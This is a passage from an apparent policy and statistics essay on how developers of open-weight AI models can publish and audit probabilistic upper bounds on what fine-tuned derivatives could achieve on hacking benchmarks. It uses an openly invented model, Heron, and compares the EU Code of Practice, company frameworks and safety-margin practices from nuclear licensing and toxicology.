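For a 90% bound, π can be at most 1.8%. Suppose the record covers three years and contains one jump (these figures are also invented). If jumps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is 28%, and the bound fails with probability 34%. A single jump is weak evidence about the rate, but it does not support a π below 2%.

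The separate regime makes sense for the central forecast. A developer can fit that forecast to models released since 2025 because they resemble its own. For the margin, the developer should keep the jump at full weight unless it can defend a very small π. It can also publish the 9-point margin, labelled as a bound that assumes no new training method of comparable importance.

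## Combining the margins into one claim and checking it

Errors from whole past releases include every source of error, but a 95% bound based on them needs at least 19 comparable releases. A developer with fewer can estimate a margin for each source separately and combine the margins.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron (Heron and all its figures are invented). The developer forecasts that the best derivative will solve 42% of a test of 200 hacking tasks within a year. It has decided in advance to publish the weights only if it can show, with 95% probability, that no derivative will exceed 65%. It has four upper margins, each at the 95% level:

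- 3 points for measurement, meaning noise in the test scores
- 6 points for recipes that nobody has tried
- 8 points for the new model family
- 10 points for better methods and data over the year, estimated from past releases after removing the effects of recipes and family, which would otherwise count twice

### Three ways to add four margins

If the four errors are normal and independent, each margin is 1.645 standard deviations. The variances add, so the squares of the margins add too, and the combined margin is

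√(3² + 6² + 8² + 10²) = √209 = 14.5 points.

The bound is then 56.5%, and the developer can release the model. If the errors instead rise and fall together, the margins add directly to 27 points, the bound is 69%, and the developer cannot release the model.

For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between every pair of errors. The combined margin is √(209 + 520ρ). It reaches 23 points, the distance from the forecast to the threshold, when ρ is about 0.62. The developer can therefore release Heron if it believes the correlation is 0.5, but not if it believes the correlation is 0.7.

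A developer that knows nothing about how the errors depend on each other can use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 5% among the four sources as it would among several releases. Each error then has a 1.25% chance of exceeding its limit, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.241. The margins become 4.1, 8.2, 10.9 and 13.6 points, which add up to 36.8, so the bound is 78.8%. Dividing the 5% unequally would lower the bound by only about half a point. The method still assumes that each error is normally distributed.

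The last bound is higher than the one for errors that always move together because perfect correlation is the worst case only if the errors are jointly normal. Otherwise, errors that exceed their margins in different releases can be worse. Suppose two errors each exceed their margins in 5% of releases. If these are the same releases, the sum of the errors exceeds the combined margin 5% of the time. If they are different releases, and the other error is just under its margin each time, the sum exceeds the combined margin almost 10% of the time.

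| Assumption | Margin | Bound | Chance of exceeding 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 14.5 points | 56.5% | 0.4% |
| Recipes and time move together, the others are independent | 18.1 points | 60.1% | 1.9% |
| Recipes, family and time move together, measurement is independent | 24.2 points | 66.2% | 5.9% |
| All four move together | 27.0 points | 69.0% | 8.1% |
| No assumption about dependence | 36.8 points | 78.8% | At most 32% |

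The release decision depends entirely on which row the developer chooses, and the four margins don't indicate which to choose. There are reasons to prefer the third row. Noise in the test scores has little to do with what outsiders invent. But a new method, such as the reasoning training of January 2025, can produce large errors from the other three sources at once, because it is an untried recipe, arrives during the period of the claim, and may suit some model families better than others. There is little data for estimating the correlation, so the developer should choose the row before calculating the bound and publish the other rows beside it.

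### Margins near 0% and 100%

Adding margins in percentage points works tolerably for a forecast of 42%, but for a forecast near 100% it can give a bound above 100%. The developer can instead add the margins in log-odds (the logit scale), as with past errors. The rise from 42% to 52% is 0.40 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 1.5. The same multiplication takes a model from 85% to 89.4%, or from 4% to 5.9%.

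Heron's four margins come to 1.09 in log-odds if the errors move together. The table applies this total to three forecasts.

| Central forecast | Bound from adding 27 points | Bound from adding 1.09 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 31% | 11.0% |
| 42% | 69% | 68.3% |
| 85% | 112% | 94.4% |

The scale barely affects Heron but matters a great deal for the model at 4%. A bound of 11% may be too low, because a model can fail many tasks for one shared reason, such as not knowing how to use the test software. Once someone fixes that, the score may jump. A developer should use the scale on which past errors were about the same size at all levels of performance. Without a record of past errors, publishing the higher of the two limits is safer for a low-scoring model.

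Log-odds are undefined at a measured success rate of 0%, so the developer has to bound the true rate using the number of tasks. A model that fails all five independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

### The published claim

If the developer adopts the third row of the dependence table, the bound is 66.2%, just over the 65% threshold. The developer could bring it under the threshold by claiming 94% probability instead of 95%, or by covering a shorter period. If time errors grow with the square root of time, a six-month claim has a time margin of 7.1 points and a bound of 63.3%. But the weights will still be available after six months, so shortening the claim doesn't reduce the later risk. The developer should choose the probability and the period in advance, based on the decision the claim has to support.

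More evidence is a better way to lower the bound. The developer lets vetted outside teams fine-tune Heron on its own servers, and their results halve the family margin to 4 points without changing the forecast. The combined margin is now

√(3² + (6 + 4 + 10)²) = 20.2 points,

and the bound is 62.2%. The developer rounds up to 63%, since rounding down would reduce the probability. Z.AI took a similar route with a real model, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings before the company published the full weights.

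The developer could then publish this:

> With at least 95% probability, no version of Heron, including the released one, will solve more than 63% of the 200 tasks in version 2 of the test by 31 January 2028. The claim covers every training method, including methods not yet invented, up to 20,000 hours on the specified chip, counting the training of any earlier derivative that a new one builds on. It allows public tools and ten attempts per task. The central forecast is 42%, with margins of 3 points for measurement, 6 for recipes, 4 for family and 10 for time. We assume that the errors are normally distributed and that the last three are perfectly correlated. If all four were, the bound would be 65%. We also assume that the test's answers stay out of training data and that errors for this release come from the same distribution as past errors. The claim expires on 31 January 2028, but becomes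 void earlier if the answers leak, if the test's maintainers change the scoring, or if an audit finds an error in more than 5% of the tasks.

Outsiders can observe every event that voids the claim, and the margins are not meant to cover any of these events. The time margin, for example, exists mainly to cover new training methods, so the invention of one does not void the claim. The assumption about past errors is harder to observe, so a breach should not void the claim in hindsight just because it suggests that the assumption was wrong.

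A void claim counts as neither a success nor a breach. People can still download the model, but it has no current bound, so the developer should publish a new assessment. The developer cannot withdraw the weights, but if the new bound is above 65%, it can warn the people who defend against the relevant attacks.

### Absolute and comparative claims

Heron's claim is absolute because it sets a limit on a fixed test. A comparative claim would be that Heron is no more capable than models already available. The argument for a comparative claim is that a release adds little risk if people can already download something equally dangerous. Tse and colleagues accept this for capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, though they note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. OpenAI gave added harm more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier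 releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

A comparison also has a statistical advantage. A new training method is likely to improve both models, so part of the error cancels. If the errors for two models have margins *a* and *b* and correlation *r*, the margin for their difference is

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*).

Kestrel, also invented, is an existing open-weight model whose best derivative should reach 40% in the same year. Both models have a time margin of 10 points and a recipe margin of 6, with a correlation of 0.8 between the models. For the difference between the two models, the time margin is then 6.3 points and the recipe margin is 3.8. Heron's original family margin is 8 points, but Kestrel's is only 2 because people have already fine-tuned it. The measurement margin is 3 points for each model. If the four sources are independent, the total margin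 for the difference is 11.8 points, compared with 14.5 for the absolute claim about Heron.

That is a real gain, but it does not justify "no more capable". Heron's forecast is two points higher than Kestrel's, so the 95% bound on the difference is about 14 points. Heron's forecast would have to fall to about 28% for the developer to claim, with 95% probability, that Heron's best derivative will not beat Kestrel's. When two models have equal forecasts, each has about an even chance of scoring higher.

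Unequal fine-tuning can also determine which model scores higher. Suppose Heron scores 31% as released and Kestrel scores 35%, and the same fine-tuning effort would raise Heron to 42% and Kestrel to 40%.

| Comparison | Heron | Kestrel | Heron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 31% | 35% | −4 points |
| Only Heron fine-tuned | 42% | 35% | +7 points |
| Both fine-tuned | 42% | 40% | +2 points |

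OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was of the second kind, which tends to err on the cautious side by overstating what the new model adds. A comparison of released versions can err in the other direction, as the table shows. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the evaluation organisation METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks. A lead of a few points therefore means little unless the evaluator made a similar effort with both models.

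OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a proxy for what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. But OpenAI can monitor o3's users or withdraw the model, so equal scores for o3 and an open-weight model do not mean that the two are equally available to attackers.

The small increases that comparative claims allow can also add up. Suppose a rule lets each developer exceed the best available model by three points because that difference is considered immaterial. If the best model starts at 42% and each release adds three points, the eighth reaches 66% and passes Heron's danger threshold, although every developer complied with the rule. Tse and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend.

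A fixed baseline prevents the drift. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability by the help a model gives a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, a baseline that later models do not change. But a release could exceed the 2021 baseline by a wide margin and still add almost nothing to what people can download today. A developer can state both kinds of bound, but only the absolute one limits the total. If Heron's absolute bound is above the danger threshold, a good comparative result shows only that others have already released something as dangerous, or may have, not that the danger is acceptable.

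### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting write that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

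The Code's signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This last factor comes close to requiring margins based on past errors. But the Code sets no size, probability or method for the margin, and developers may express the risk itself in words such as "moderate". A developer could therefore comply by backtesting 20 releases or by writing a paragraph of judgment.

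Signatories to the Code commit to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the techniques. For open weights, that could mean matching well-funded teams that have months to work, while the Code's example of a reasonable testing period is at least 20 business days.

Before release, the developer must also give the EU's AI Office a report that includes details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and normally every six months for its most capable models. The six-month requirement does not apply if the model's capabilities have not changed. For Heron, the developer might argue that they have not changed because the weights are the same, even though outsiders have raised the best score by 15 points.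 The Code lists "further post-training" as a possible change in capability but does not specify who does it. The AI Office could resolve this by confirming that training by outsiders counts.

The Code also allows a comparative claim, in which a developer treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. The developer must know enough about the reference model and add a wider margin for what it does not know. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have passed a full assessment, which limits how far small increases can add up from one model to the next. However, developers may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies can skip external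 evaluation.

### What company frameworks require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company complies with the Code and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from a model later, and it commits to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. It also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

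The *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 has a similar passage on elicitation, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI aims to approximate what a capable attacker could extract, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do this when it plans to release the weights. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that this version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. The elicitation passage partly addresses his criticism for open-weight releases, but an example is weaker than a requirement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the words "lower bound" because the exercise is meant to find an upper bound. The framework would need to state a margin to get from a lower bound to an upper bound.

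OpenAI sometimes applies a margin without giving it a number. It treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a hosted model it was still developing. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 1% chance or a 20% chance. For Heron, a 1% standard would permit release only if the errors were independent, while a 20% standard would permit it in every row of the table except the last.

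OpenAI's more recent measures depend on the company controlling the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, monitoring, safety cases and a review before each stage of deployment. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the sandboxes and monitoring. The written standards may also change. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

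Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations, explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and safeguards that it applies before a model reaches a critical capability level. Acting early is another way to build in a margin. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

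### Margins in nuclear licensing and toxicology

Engineers who license nuclear reactors face the same problem of combining uncertainties. They once chose a pessimistic value for every important input to an accident simulation. Since 1988, US rules have also allowed a realistic simulation with a separate estimate of its uncertainty. Analysts commonly apply the 95%/95% standard by checking whether the worst of 59 runs stays below a limit, such as a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

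This method needs no rule for adding margins, because each run varies all the inputs at once and the physics model combines their uncertainties. If the analysts know that two inputs are related, they can sample them jointly. A developer could likewise simulate thousands of possible years for Heron, including some in which a new training method affects recipes, family and time at once. But it would have to invent much of the joint distribution, and if the simulation is wrong, 59 runs of it would give a precise answer that doesn't apply to Heron.

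Toxicologists, who work with less knowledge, take a dose that caused no harm in animals and divide it by uncertainty factors to get a safe dose for people. The usual factors are 10 for differences between animals and humans and 10 for differences among humans, for a combined factor of 100. Multiplying the factors adds the margins on a logarithmic scale, which treats the errors as moving together. If the errors were independent, with normally distributed logarithms, and each 10 were a 95% limit, the combined 95% limit would be only 10^√2, or about 26.

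The combined factor can also become too large to be useful, as when five factors of 10 multiply to 100,000. In 2002, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended a maximum total of 3,000, and advised against setting a safe dose at all when four or more areas each need a full factor of 10. For a release bound, this suggests that a developer with poor evidence on every source should collect more data before publishing any number.

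In toxicology, regulators apply the standard factor unless someone provides data that justify a smaller one. A regulator could likewise set a default family margin of 8 points and let developers reduce it with fine-tuning results. Developers would then have a reason to measure their errors, whereas now they may only find reasons to widen their margins. The default has to be large enough to create this incentive, and choosing it requires a record of errors from past releases.

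### Objections to publishing such bounds

Some developers will object that honest bounds are too wide to permit any release. With no assumption about dependence, Heron's forecast could be no higher than about 28% to stay under the threshold. Even under the assumption in the third row of the dependence table, it could be no higher than 40.8%. If almost nobody can satisfy a rule, people are likely to ignore it or invent smaller margins.

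The width matters less for models far below the threshold. A model with a forecast of 20% passes under every assumption in the table. For models closer to the threshold, developers can do more trial fine-tuning or give vetted users controlled access before releasing the weights. A regulator could also accept a lower probability, which would make the accepted risk explicit. At 80%, the original Heron bound in the third row would be 54.4%. If a wide bound still blocks a release, the cause is a lack of knowledge, which a narrower bound would only hide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

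Another objection is that numbers make guesses look more precise than they are. "At most 63% with 95% probability" looks like a measurement, but it depends on a guessed correlation. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to publish whole numbers together with the bounds under other assumptions. The range from 56.5% to 78.8% shows the uncertainty better than either end alone. Replacing the number with "low risk" would rely on the same guess and make it impossible to check. Journalists and officials may still quote the 95% without the assumptions, so the most important assumption should be in the same sentence as the number.

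A bound on a benchmark score is also not a bound on harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what happens outside the test. A test may therefore overstate practical usefulness or miss a dangerous behaviour.

For upper limits, there is a partial reply in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which argues that success on its hacking tests would not prove that a model had reached High capability, but that poor performance strongly suggests the model lacks necessary skills. If so, a low upper bound on the score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. This holds only if an attacker needs the skills the test measures. The 65% threshold therefore needs its own evidence, such as trials of what people can do with models at different scores, and that evidence will have a margin too. If the true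 danger point could be as low as 60%, Heron's bound of 63% is no longer low enough.

### Scoring the bounds afterwards

Once claims expire, anyone can count the breaches, but a short record says little about a method's true coverage. The table assumes independent releases.

| Result | True coverage 95% | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach in 10 releases | 60% | 35% | 11% |
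| Two or more breaches in 10 | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| No breach in 20 releases | 36% | 12% | 1% |

A method that fails four times as often as claimed has an 11% chance of getting through ten releases without a breach. An auditor who rejects any method with two or more breaches in ten releases would catch this one 62% of the time and wrongly reject a sound method 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the developer would need 59 releases without a breach, the same number as in the nuclear rule. Ten releases from the same year contain less information than the table implies, because their errors are not independent.

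A breach count treats a score of 64% the same as a score of 95%. The interval score also takes account of how far the outcome missed and how wide the forecast was. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance from *y* to the interval, if *y* is outside it).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 20 times as much to the score as a point of width. The interval's upper end is a 95% upper bound if each tail has a 5% probability.

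Suppose one developer always states an interval from 35% to 57%, and another always states 30% to 69%. In nine of ten releases, the outcome falls within both intervals. If the tenth outcome is 62%, the narrower intervals score 10 × 22 + 20 × 5 = 320 and the wider ones score 10 × 39 = 390, so the first developer has the better (lower) score despite the breach. If the tenth outcome is 68%, the first developer's score rises to 440, and the second developer's is better. A single result can reverse the ranking, so this score does not remove the problem of small samples. For a developer that publishes only an upper bound, the pinball loss serves the same purpose.

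Both measures depend on someone looking for breaches. If nobody tests Heron's derivatives, its bound will appear to have held. The record should therefore include how many derivatives people tested, how they chose them, and which claims became void. If a developer has ten claims with no breaches but four became void, only six were tested to the end, and a method with 80% coverage has a 26% chance of passing all six.

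### Who should keep the record

A developer benefits from a low bound when it decides to release a model, but a breach may come a year later, when the model's reputation is established and the staff are working on its successor. Scoring rules reward accurate forecasts only if someone cares about the score. The developer can also influence the result less visibly, by choosing a favorable dependence assumption, a test on which scores are hard to raise, or a long list of conditions that void the bound. If it makes ten internal forecasts and publishes the most convenient one, the published bounds will be breached too often even if the method is formally correct.

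Developers would prevent much of this by registering a dated record of their threshold, probability, period and method for combining margins before the final tests, then adding the forecast and bound before release. The Code requires signatories to confirm their general risk framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but they choose their own risk tiers, and the framework need not include any of these statistical details.

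The AI Office is well placed to keep the record in Europe because it will already receive reports on margins and later updates. It could compare developers and give more weight to past accuracy when it reviews their next release. But the Code's signatories report to the Office rather than to the public, so outsiders might never see the record. Many open-weight developers may also not be covered by the Code.

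Hosting platforms could select derivatives for testing, because they list derivatives, show downloads and often know which model a derivative came from. But they compete by attracting popular models, so they are a poor choice to be the only judge of the results.

Independent evaluators could do the testing. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. About 98% considered such audits technically feasible. The survey did not ask about checking a forecast a year later, which requires funding that lasts beyond the release. The Code prevents developers from delaying publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

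One workable arrangement would be to list the claims in a public register and have an evaluator with no stake in the release keep the test questions private and score the derivatives at expiry. Developers could pay for that scoring in advance, so that none could save money by neglecting an old model. If all developers pooled their results, they would also reach the 19 comparable releases sooner than any one company could.
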